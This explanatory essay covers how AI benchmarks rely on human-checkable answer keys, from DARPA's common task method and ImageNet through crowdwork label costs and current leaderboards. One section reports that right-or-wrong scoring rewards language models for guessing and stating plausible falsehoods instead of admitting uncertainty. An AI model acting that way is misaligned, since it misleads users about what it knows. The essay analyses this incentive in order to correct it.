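# Why AI benchmarks depend on answers people can check

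## What an answer key is, and what scoring without one means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Researchers run benchmarks to see whether a new method beats an old one, and companies quote the results when they release a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

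Most benchmarks work like a school exam. Someone writes the questions and records the answers in an answer key, and a model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. The answers in the key are the benchmark's ground truth, which means they are treated as correct in scoring, whether or not they are.

Writing an answer key takes human work, especially when the questions are hard. A key also limits a benchmark to questions that somebody has already answered. In principle, label-free evaluation avoids both problems by scoring models without human-supplied answers or grades for the test items. Several label-free methods exist, but most benchmarks still use answer keys.

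### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into a task, a dataset, a metric and a public ranking, or leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit. The dataset has one part for training models and another for testing them, the metric is the share of test images that a model names correctly, and the leaderboard ranks models by that share. This arrangement comes from shared tests that DARPA, the US defence research agency, introduced in the late 1980s. Benchmarks for today's language models usually supply only test questions.

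The metric is where the answer key comes in. Freiesleben and Zezulka write a model's error on a benchmark of $n$ items as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The function $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The answer key is the list of all the $y_i$.

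Researchers usually want to know how a model would do on new questions of the same sort. A benchmark score estimates this if the test data are independent of the model (so nobody trained the model on them), the items are independent samples from one source, and there are enough of them. None of these conditions requires the answer key to be correct. If the key is bad, a large, clean sample gives an accurate estimate only of how often the model agrees with that key.

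### One question, from draft to score

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, is a good benchmark to follow through these steps because its questions are easy. It tests how reliably leading models handle elementary tasks, using 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign with multicoloured letters and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The key reads "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". The other three prompts in the family ask for the colours of other letters in other pictures.

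Making that key took a lot of human work. The team kept a draft prompt only if at least one model on a test panel failed it at least once in four tries. Four people who had not worked on the prompt then tried to solve it with pen and paper, and a reviewer compared their answers with the key. The team dropped 64 of the 315 draft families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original prompt. It dropped another 115 after an audit found faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong key or a variant that changed the task.

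When a model takes the exam, it answers each prompt six times, without search or other tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then receives the prompt, the response and the stored answer, and returns yes or no. A simple text comparison would reject correct answers written in a different form, such as "ten" for "10" or "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the ordinary score for the prompt is $c/6$. Kelly and colleagues also compute the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

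$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Pass^4 is a much harsher measure than an ordinary score. A model with five correct answers out of six has an ordinary score of 83%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. For a family, the team multiplies the four prompts' pass^4 values together, so a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. On the family measure, which requires sixteen correct answers, four to each of four prompts, they averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 on the family measure. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the team picked prompts that at least one model had already gotten wrong. But most of the 18 ranked models came out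 after the team finished collecting prompts, so the team did not choose the prompts to make those models in particular fail.

All of this measures consistency, but it still requires an answer key, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every run. A model that always counts five coffee mugs when the picture shows four is perfectly consistent and scores zero. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall on the family measure came from prompts that a model missed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Comparing runs without a key would expose much of the second half, but it would miss every prompt on which the model repeated the same mistake. Comparing different models would not reliably catch these repeated mistakes either, because models share weak spots. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same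 variant.

### Who supplies the verdict

A machine grades Humanity's First Exam using answers that people wrote, so an automated evaluation is not necessarily label-free. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain and Singapore, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores items without direct human judgement of each answer (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). A multiple-choice test with a human-written key fits that definition. Whether an evaluation is label-free depends on where its standard of correctness comes from.

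| Source of the verdict | What people supply | Label-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer key | A correct answer for every item | No |
| Expert rubric | Grading criteria, often for every item | No |
| Human preference votes | A choice between answers, every time | No |
| Program written by people | Tests for one item, or one checker for a whole class of problems | Only with a general checker |
| Event in the world | A measurement or record of what happened | Yes, though somebody must do the measuring |
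| Another model | Instructions, and usually a sample of human grades to test the judge | Only if the judge sees no key or item-specific rubric |
| The model's own coherence | Nothing for individual items | Yes |

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. If experts write a new one for each question, it is a looser form of answer key, in which they describe what a good answer contains instead of writing the answer itself. Preference voting doesn't require a key, but a person has to cast every vote by comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Scoring single answers for qualities such as clarity or structure also takes human raters, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes this method as costly, slow and hard to scale.

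A program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions is a verifier. Some verifiers rely on an answer key and others don't. Coding benchmarks often run a model's code against tests that a person wrote for that one problem, and those tests serve as the key. A program that checks whether two numbers multiply to a third needs no key, because it can check any proposed factorization, even of a number that nobody has factored. People can write a general verifier like this once and use it for a whole class of problems.

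Some tests check predictions against measurements of the world rather than annotators' judgments. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures, and the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. It makes sense to count such tests as label-free, although laboratory work and surveys can cost far more than annotation.

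Human work is easiest to overlook when one model grades another. A reference-free judge is a language model that grades answers without seeing a correct one, so nobody has to label the individual items, but people still have to decide whether to trust the judge. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of classification schemes in software engineering, two people and five candidate judges each rated 11 taxonomies against 12 criteria, for 132 ratings each. Three of the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other (0.588 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers kept only those three, so the human grading was used to choose the judges instead of to score the test itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this sort of check whenever a model does the grading.

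Evaluation by coherence departs furthest from using an answer key, since it looks only at how well a model's outputs or internal states fit together. (Peer prediction, a related idea, scores answers by how well they predict the answers of others.) *Circe* (2026), for instance, scores a model's answers without labels, by how consistently the model's internal components interact. To show that the method worked, however, the researchers tested it on four benchmarks with human answer keys.

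### What people can check, and what they cannot

How much a grader needs an answer key depends on the question. A person can check some answers unaided. Anyone with normal sight can count the mugs in a picture, and people typically needed about a minute for the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam. A key is still useful for these questions because people make mistakes. On the original prompts that survived the filtering, individual solvers were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-attempt scores of the best models on the whole exam. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so a person who sees the model's answer might be right more often. Still, a single unaided grader could well introduce more errors than the strongest models make.

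Most people can check some other answers only with a key. Humanity's Last Exam, whose name the Google benchmark plays on, has 2,500 closed-ended questions across dozens of subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the questions required graduate-level expertise and that the organizers rejected any that leading models could already answer. A chemist may be able to judge a chemistry answer without the key, but everyone else, and any program that does the marking, has to rely on it. A large part of the key's appeal is that a few hours of an expert's work can be reused in every later test of every model, but everyone who uses the benchmark then depends on that expert having been right.

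Some questions have answers that nobody can check yet, such as whether a proposed line of research will pay off or what a new policy will have done in thirty years. An answer to an unsolved problem can sometimes be checked, though. Kelly and colleagues cite a recent formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language whose software checks each step of a proof. Mathematicians had no answer key for that problem, but they could use Lean to check a proof, provided that somebody had stated the theorem correctly. The hard cases have no key, no verifier and no event due soon that would settle the answer. In those cases an evaluator can wait, ask for opinions, or look for signs of coherence and agreement.

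### Incentives or the logic of measurement

Benchmarks may depend on human answers because of incentives, the logic of measurement, or both. The error formula gives some support to the second explanation, because it requires a correct answer $y_i$ to compare with the model's answer. But the formula doesn't specify where $y_i$ comes from. It can come from measuring a protein, and a program that tests solutions can make a stored answer unnecessary, so measurement alone doesn't explain why people so often write the answers.

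Convenience probably explains much of why benchmarks depend on answers people can check. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate pushes evaluators towards "constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", at the expense of what they want to know. If that is right, these incentives influence which questions enter a benchmark as well as how they are marked.

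Whether an evaluator logically needs an answer key depends on what they want to conclude. *Validity*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test alone. Suppose a model gives six different answers to a factual question with one correct answer. Without a key, an evaluator can conclude that at least five are wrong. If the model gives the same answer six times, the evaluator learns that it is stable, but little about whether it is right.

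## How shared tests and leaderboards became the rule

Scoring AI systems against stored answers became standard largely because DARPA needed evidence that the research it funded was producing progress. In the mid-1980s, the agency wanted to fund speech recognition research again after a break of roughly ten years, and it settled on a contest in which every team took the same test. Researchers call this arrangement the common task method, or common task framework.

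### How the method works

Speech recognition is a good example because DARPA started there.

1. The funder chooses a task and a measure of success. Here the task is to turn recorded speech into text, and the measure is the share of words that a system gets right.
2. Every team receives the same training data, in this case recordings with correct transcripts.
3. The funder holds back a separate set of recordings and transcripts. For the test, the teams get these recordings but not the transcripts.
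4. A neutral body compares each team's output with the withheld transcripts and reports the scores. For DARPA, the standards institute NIST did this job.

In the original version, the winning team also got the grant, and every team had to share its methods, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research based on archives and 45 interviews.

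A transcript makes an unusually good answer key because anyone who knows the language can write down what a recording says, two people will mostly agree on it, and the work costs little compared with a research grant. DARPA also chose the problems and divided them into smaller tasks that teams could achieve and judges could measure, so it never had to find out how well the method would work on a problem without such a key.

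### Why withheld answers suited DARPA

DARPA had funded AI very differently in earlier decades. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its first computing programmes, believed in funding "people, not projects", and in 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded. Koch and Peterson quote an official history in which a 1980s programme manager had to judge researchers' presentations by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Researchers kept a code of silence about each other's failures, so managers had no better evidence.

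John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had complained about this sort of research long before. A 1966 report by his committee was pessimistic about machine translation. In 1969 he wrote a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) quotes his remark that researchers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He objected that they built elaborate systems, spent a great deal, and learned nothing that anyone else could rely on. Koch and Peterson think his criticism largely ended US funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one speech programme in the early 1970s.

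Any new programme therefore had to withstand Pierce's objection. Koch and Peterson trace the idea of a scored contest to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, who proposed it in 1985. His colleague Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, gives Wayne most of the credit and argues that no other kind of speech programme could have won funding in the United States at the time.

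The withheld answers mattered because a laboratory's own figures were weak evidence. Orr and Kang give an example from 1960s research on getting computers to read handwriting. One team reported that its method recognized 78.4% of hand-printed characters. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, then tried the same method on characters they had collected from 50 people, and it recognized 19.6%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new characters were harder to read, but an outsider who saw only the first figure could not know how far to trust it.

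If a neutral party holds the answers, a team cannot tune its system to them or report only the examples that went well. A manager who doesn't understand the system can still read the score, compare it with last year's, and show both to whoever controls the budget. Orr and Kang describe this as basing funding decisions on numbers rather than leaving them to individuals.

The first contest also settled a scientific argument that years of debate had not. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. The research company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which works out the most probable words from statistics of recorded speech. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. Everyone involved knew that counting correct words was a crude measure, since it ignores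 whether a wrong word changes the meaning, but it was enough to show which approach worked better.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different history, in which the 1987 result helped bring on a 25-year AI winter, a slump in interest and funding. That may be fair for rule-based AI, but it seems to get the order wrong for speech recognition, where the slump came first and the contests brought money back.

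Researchers were unhappy with the regular tests at first. One told Liberman they were "like being in first grade again". But laboratories soon began testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, because researchers could see at once from a quick score whether a change had helped. Some groups joined the contests without DARPA funding. The method probably lasted beyond the budget problem that produced it because it had become useful to the people it was meant to supervise.

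### From a funder's contest to a public ranking

DARPA and NIST carried the method into other language tasks, including document search at the TREC workshops from 1992. Other researchers copied it without a funder or a referee. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 textbook, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, started what became the UCI machine learning repository by putting several datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers could now train a system on part of a public dataset, test it on the rest, and publish the result.

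Putting test sets online removed a safeguard that DARPA had cared about. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that under statistical theory a test set should be locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. A public test is far more convenient, but it relies on each team's honesty to keep the system and its designers from learning from the test answers.

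The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, kept its final answers secret. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and set aside three million for testing. A public leaderboard showed how close each team was to the target, and about 40,000 teams entered.

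Netflix spent almost nothing on its answer key, because customers had already rated the films for their own purposes. The key was also hard to dispute, since it recorded the customers' own stated opinions. But Netflix never used the winning system. Orr and Kang report that it combined 104 algorithms, and that Netflix's engineers didn't think the extra accuracy justified the work of running it. By 2009 the company had also moved into streaming and could see what people watched, paused and abandoned, so predicting star ratings mattered less. The leaderboard accurately measured how well systems predicted ratings, but its scoring rule couldn't account for this change in the business.

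ImageNet did more than any other contest to make leaderboards central to AI. In the contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, programs had to name the main object in a photograph. It used about 1.3 million images labelled by crowdworkers. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but training on graphics chips allowed its makers to make it far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Many researchers concluded that bigger networks and bigger labelled datasets would keep raising scores, and for a long time they did.

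The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a benchmark released in 2018, went further by combining several tasks into one ranking. In one task a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in another whether one sentence follows from the other. DARPA had wanted transcripts and Netflix had wanted ratings, so their scores measured something they could use. But GLUE's score stood for general language understanding, a broad ability that nobody had defined very precisely.

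### What the critics object to

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object to this step in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think researchers make a similar claim when they treat ImageNet and GLUE as measures of general vision or general language understanding. Each benchmark is a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular reasons, and a high score is evidence about that collection.

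They accept that benchmarks are useful but question the claims people base on them. Even if every answer in GLUE's answer key were correct, a high score would still not support a claim of "general understanding."

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks narrowed the standards for AI research. In most sciences, they say, reviewers and later researchers judge a result over time by whether it is new, whether it explains anything, how simple it is and what it costs. A benchmark replaces all of these criteria with a score for predictive accuracy, available the same day. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single very productive crop.

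Koch and Peterson's main quantitative evidence is a count of methods in 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks began to rise sharply in 2013, while the number on other approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, stayed roughly flat even as the field grew. They explain this partly through career incentives. If a paper's importance depends on beating the best existing score, the safest plan for a researcher is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

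They also describe a change in how papers presented results. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Later papers mostly printed a table of final accuracies with the highest in bold, which doesn't show whether a method needs only a hundredth of the data.

Neural networks may have taken over because they worked better. The publication counts can't rule this out, and Koch and Peterson give much of the credit to faster chips, larger datasets and corporate money. Benchmarks alone evidently don't produce a monoculture, since by their account many kinds of method flourished side by side in the 1990s and 2000s, when benchmarks were already in wide use. More likely, benchmarks sped up the shift once one method began to benefit more than the others from scale. Koch and Peterson also concede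 the main point in favour of benchmarks, which is that AI made its most dramatic progress after outsiders set its agenda, and largely for that reason.

The choice of tests is also concentrated. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets AI researchers used between 2015 and 2020. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to Koch's 2023 summary. Researchers on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets, and the most widely used ones came from a few elite institutions. Researchers also often borrowed datasets built for other tasks. Orr and Kang mention a dataset for testing shopping recommendations that is now commonly used to test whether software can detect sentiment in written reviews.

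Each research team has good reason to borrow an existing dataset, because building one takes time and money and reviewers already know the established ones. When many teams do this, a few groups' decisions about what to ask and which answers to accept shape a lot of research that those groups never had in mind.

### Rankings can hold up where scores do not

Hardt accepts nearly all of these criticisms but still thinks benchmarks worked. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and defends them by distinguishing a model's score from its place in the ranking.

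The evidence comes from image recognition. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as they do on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. This held even though researchers had used CIFAR-10 in more than 15,000 papers, which by the usual standards should have made its results unreliable. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but differed from it in as many other ways as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking came out the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

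Some arithmetic shows why a ranking can survive a poor answer key. Take a test of yes-or-no questions on which a fraction $e$ of the stored answers are wrong, and suppose that these errors have nothing to do with which questions a model finds hard. A model with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

With 10% of the key wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8, but the better model still comes first, as it would for any $e$ below one half on a large enough test. This result depends on the key's errors being unrelated to the models' errors. If one model has learned the same misconception as the people who wrote the key, it gains an unfair advantage and the order can flip.

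Other evidence suggests that rankings can be unreliable. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above benchmark gains, cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winner often depends on the choice of test set. It also cites findings that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. These results are probably compatible with Hardt's, because the ImageNet models he discusses span years of large improvements, while the lottery matters most when two methods are nearly tied. A ranking can reliably separate a 2012 model from a 2016 model but still be weak evidence of which of this month's top two is better.

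Hardt also thinks the defence weakens for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, so outsiders don't know how much a model's training prepared it for a given test, and a worse model may score higher just because it was better prepared. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before the test. Combining rankings from many tasks into one is a separate problem and, like combining votes in an election, has no perfect solution. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones.

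Hardt considers it an existential problem that people are running out of ways to test models that outperform them. Models could grade each other, with a small set of human labels to correct the graders' biases. But he reports that when the tested model is at least as good as its grader, even the best possible correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

A sound ranking can help a researcher choose between two designs. But a hospital that wants to know how often a system will be wrong needs the score itself, which Hardt says does not replicate.

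### Why one group cannot change the rule alone

A developer whose model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing can expect a lower score on most benchmarks. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by declining, so answering is the better strategy however small $p$ is.

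A penalty for errors changes the sum. If each wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. Take a model that is 60% sure. Without a penalty it expects 0.6 points and should answer. With three points off per error it expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should decline. At that penalty, answering pays only above 75% confidence.

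Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses when uncertain has an advantage over one that admits it doesn't know.

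Most of the researchers on the paper worked at OpenAI, which suggests that even a leading developer has trouble acting alone on this problem. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines far more often and makes many fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

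Publishing a new test for made-up facts doesn't fix this, because a developer can do badly on it and still lead on all the established ones. The owner of an established benchmark could change its scoring, but new results would no longer be comparable with old ones, and comparison is the main reason people use it. Developers can't easily switch benchmarks either. Orr and Kang observe that developers have to report each new model's results on the tests used for its predecessors, and that Google reported results on more than 50 benchmarks when it launched its first Gemini models. All of these people might prefer a different rule, but each would lose something by being the first to change. Because so much research relies on a few datasets, though, a handful of benchmark owners could change a great deal by acting together.

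Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer and a model can adjust to it. In a small experiment, they tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer watching the leaderboard would leave it out. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard improved all four models' results at every penalty tested. When there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points per error, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

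The safeguard itself needs no answer key, but the researchers used SimpleQA's stored answers to find out that it helped.

### What a current index rewards

Some later tests do penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues mention a recent "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A more prominent example is AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology for the firm's combined index, bases 10% of the index on accuracy in this test and another 5% on the hallucination rate. That rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer.

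This scheme in effect penalizes each error, though the size of the penalty isn't fixed. If a model gets 1,500 of the questions right, gets 750 wrong and declines 750, answering one more question incorrectly would lower its index score by about twice as much as answering it correctly would raise it. The model should therefore answer only when it is more than about 67% sure. The idea of penalizing errors has thus reached a major leaderboard, but only for one test, and the part that rewards declining when unsure carries a twentieth of the total weight.

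The nine evaluations in version 5.0 of the index show what a prominent ranking now relies on. Two of the classifications below take some judgement. CritPt is closest to a stored key because its grading server checks numbers, formulas and short programs. AutomationBench-AA is closest to a test because it checks whether a model completed an office task.

| What decides the score | Evaluations | Share of the index |
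|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | 35% |
| Tests of the finished work | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench-AA | 30% |
| Tests and a rubric | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| A rubric and comparisons between models | AA-Briefcase | 15% |
| A rubric | GDP.pdf | 5% |

Only three of the nine evaluations rely on a stored answer, so tests and rubrics have partly replaced the plain answer key. Language models do some of the marking in at least three. But none scores a model by its consistency or its agreement with other models, and somebody had to define success in advance for each one. Five of the nine, which carry 60% of the weight, are private, which keeps the test material from developers much as DARPA kept its transcripts from the contestants.

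## What labels cost, from crowdwork to paid experts

Researchers have to pay the people who supply a benchmark's answers. In 2008 they could buy a label for about a tenth of a cent, but by 2025 an expert's answer to a hard science question cost at least $25. Throughout this period, the cost of answers has limited what researchers could test.

### Labels for a fraction of a cent

ImageNet needed labels for 14,197,122 photographs. The makers of smaller datasets had used their own staff, and one person annotated all 12,000 images in SUN09. That was impossible at ImageNet's size, so its makers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for crowdwork, in which many people do small paid tasks. Most tasks on the platform took minutes and paid cents.

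*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) explains how the makers of such datasets kept the work cheap. To collect pictures of violins, a team would search the web for "violin" and related words such as "fiddle" or "orchestra". Workers then only had to confirm which results showed a violin, instead of naming objects from scratch. Dataset makers also relied on checking when they needed boxes drawn around objects. Drawing an accurate box costs several times as much as checking one, so having one worker draw it and a few others check it was cheaper than having even two workers draw it independently.

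Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, repeated this work for the 1.28 million training images of the ImageNet contest, and their spending gives a good idea of the price. Each screen showed 48 pictures and the name of one class, such as French bulldog, and a worker clicked on the pictures that belonged to it. Showing every image to ten workers, as in the original procedure, would have cost $240,000, so they paid for one worker per image and spent $24,000, or just under two cents for each of the 1.28 million images.

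They also relabelled COCO, a dataset in which workers mark which of 80 kinds of object appear in a picture. With one worker per image, this cost $10,000 for 82,783 images, or about 12 cents each, and the workers found only 61.9% of the objects they should have marked. Asking what is in a picture therefore cost about six times as much as asking whether it shows a bulldog, and a reasonably complete answer required several workers. This gave researchers with a fixed budget a strong reason to ask the simpler question.

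Researchers who built language benchmarks had mostly relied on trained annotators. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether non-expert workers on Mechanical Turk could replace them. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels and had ten workers label each item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In one task, workers rated 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with each other, but the average of four workers was about as good as one expert. For individual emotions, matching an expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and even ten weren't enough for fear.

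In another task, workers decided which sense of "president" a passage used. Their majority vote differed from the expert key in one of 177 cases, where the key had wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company. The crowd did slightly worse than experts at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ten workers' combined answers matched the key on 89.7% of items, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items in parts of the same dataset.

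Combining labels works because careless mistakes tend to cancel out, although voting can't correct a mistake that most workers share. It also requires answers that can be combined, which rules out a majority vote on essays. Snow and colleagues used only tasks with multiple-choice or numerical answers. So the method that made cheap labels trustworthy also favoured questions with short, fixed answers, which are the easiest to put in an answer key.

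### What the workers earned

Prices were low partly because some of the workers' time was unpaid. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) used a browser plug-in to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

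Yet the average requester, as Mechanical Turk calls its customers, paid more than $11 an hour. The figures are compatible because lower-paying requesters posted much more of the work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks, working on tasks they gave up, and doing work that requesters rejected. When Hara and colleagues left out the gaps between tasks, the median hourly pay they estimated for a stretch of work rose from $1.77 to $3.18.

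The workers chose to install the plug-in, which showed them the hourly rates of tasks, so they may not have been typical. If anything, they probably earned more than workers who don't track their hourly rate. A benchmark's budget shows what the requester paid for labels, but not the hours workers spent finding the job.

### One label each for more items

Ten labels per image made ImageNet's answers more reliable. But *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that repeated labelling can be a poor use of money if the aim is to find out which of two systems is better.

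Dorner and Hardt consider binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. An evaluator has a fixed budget for labels, each of which is correct with some probability $q$ above one half. The evaluator can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take a majority vote. They prove that, with a large enough budget, labeling each item once gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and labeling each item once was best in every case.

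The reason is easiest to see by comparing one label with three. If the better classifier's true accuracy is higher by $\epsilon$, its expected lead per item on the test is $(2q-1)\epsilon$. This is the same shrinkage that a faulty answer key causes, with $q$ as the share of the key that is right. Taking a majority vote of three labels raises the share of correct labels from $q$ to $M_3(q)$, which increases the expected lead by a factor of

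$$\frac{2M_3(q)-1}{2q-1} = 1 + 2q(1-q) \le 1.5$$

Using the same money to label three times as many items makes the lead stand out more clearly from random variation, by a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. Since 1.73 is greater than 1.5, more items are the better purchase. (The full proof needs more delicate tools, because this comparison relies on rough bounds.)

Suppose the budget covers 1,500 labels, each label is right 80% of the time, and the two classifiers are right 80% and 82% of the time, with independent errors. Three labels for each of 500 items would give an answer key that is about 90% correct, and the better classifier would score higher about 74% of the time, by a standard approximation. One label for each of 1,500 items would give a key that is only 80% correct, but the better classifier would score higher about 80% of the time.

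Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions. An evaluator who needs to know a system's actual accuracy should care more about the quality of each label. An evaluator using single labels can also pick the worse classifier if the annotators' errors favour it, for instance because its developers trained it on part of the test set. The theorem covers only questions with two possible answers.

The most important exception for expert benchmarks is when the items themselves are expensive. Photographs from the web are nearly free, but somebody has to be paid to write a hard chemistry question. By the approximation above, if labels are 80% correct, three labels per item are better than one when an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. If labels are 90% correct, the threshold is about four times. A question that takes two hours to write and 15 minutes to check costs eight times as much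 to write as to check, so it makes sense to pay for several checks.

### The price of an expert

Cheap labels became less useful as models learned to answer the questions that crowdworkers could answer. A benchmark meant to separate the best models needs questions that some of them get wrong, and writing those questions increasingly requires specialists, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate what a correct answer costs. If a model costs $C$ per attempt and is right with probability $R$, it needs $1/R$ attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $C/R$. The alternative is to hire an expert. They estimated the expert's price from the pay that a benchmark's makers reported, or from market rates such as those for specialist tutoring. For each problem, they counted whichever option was cheaper.

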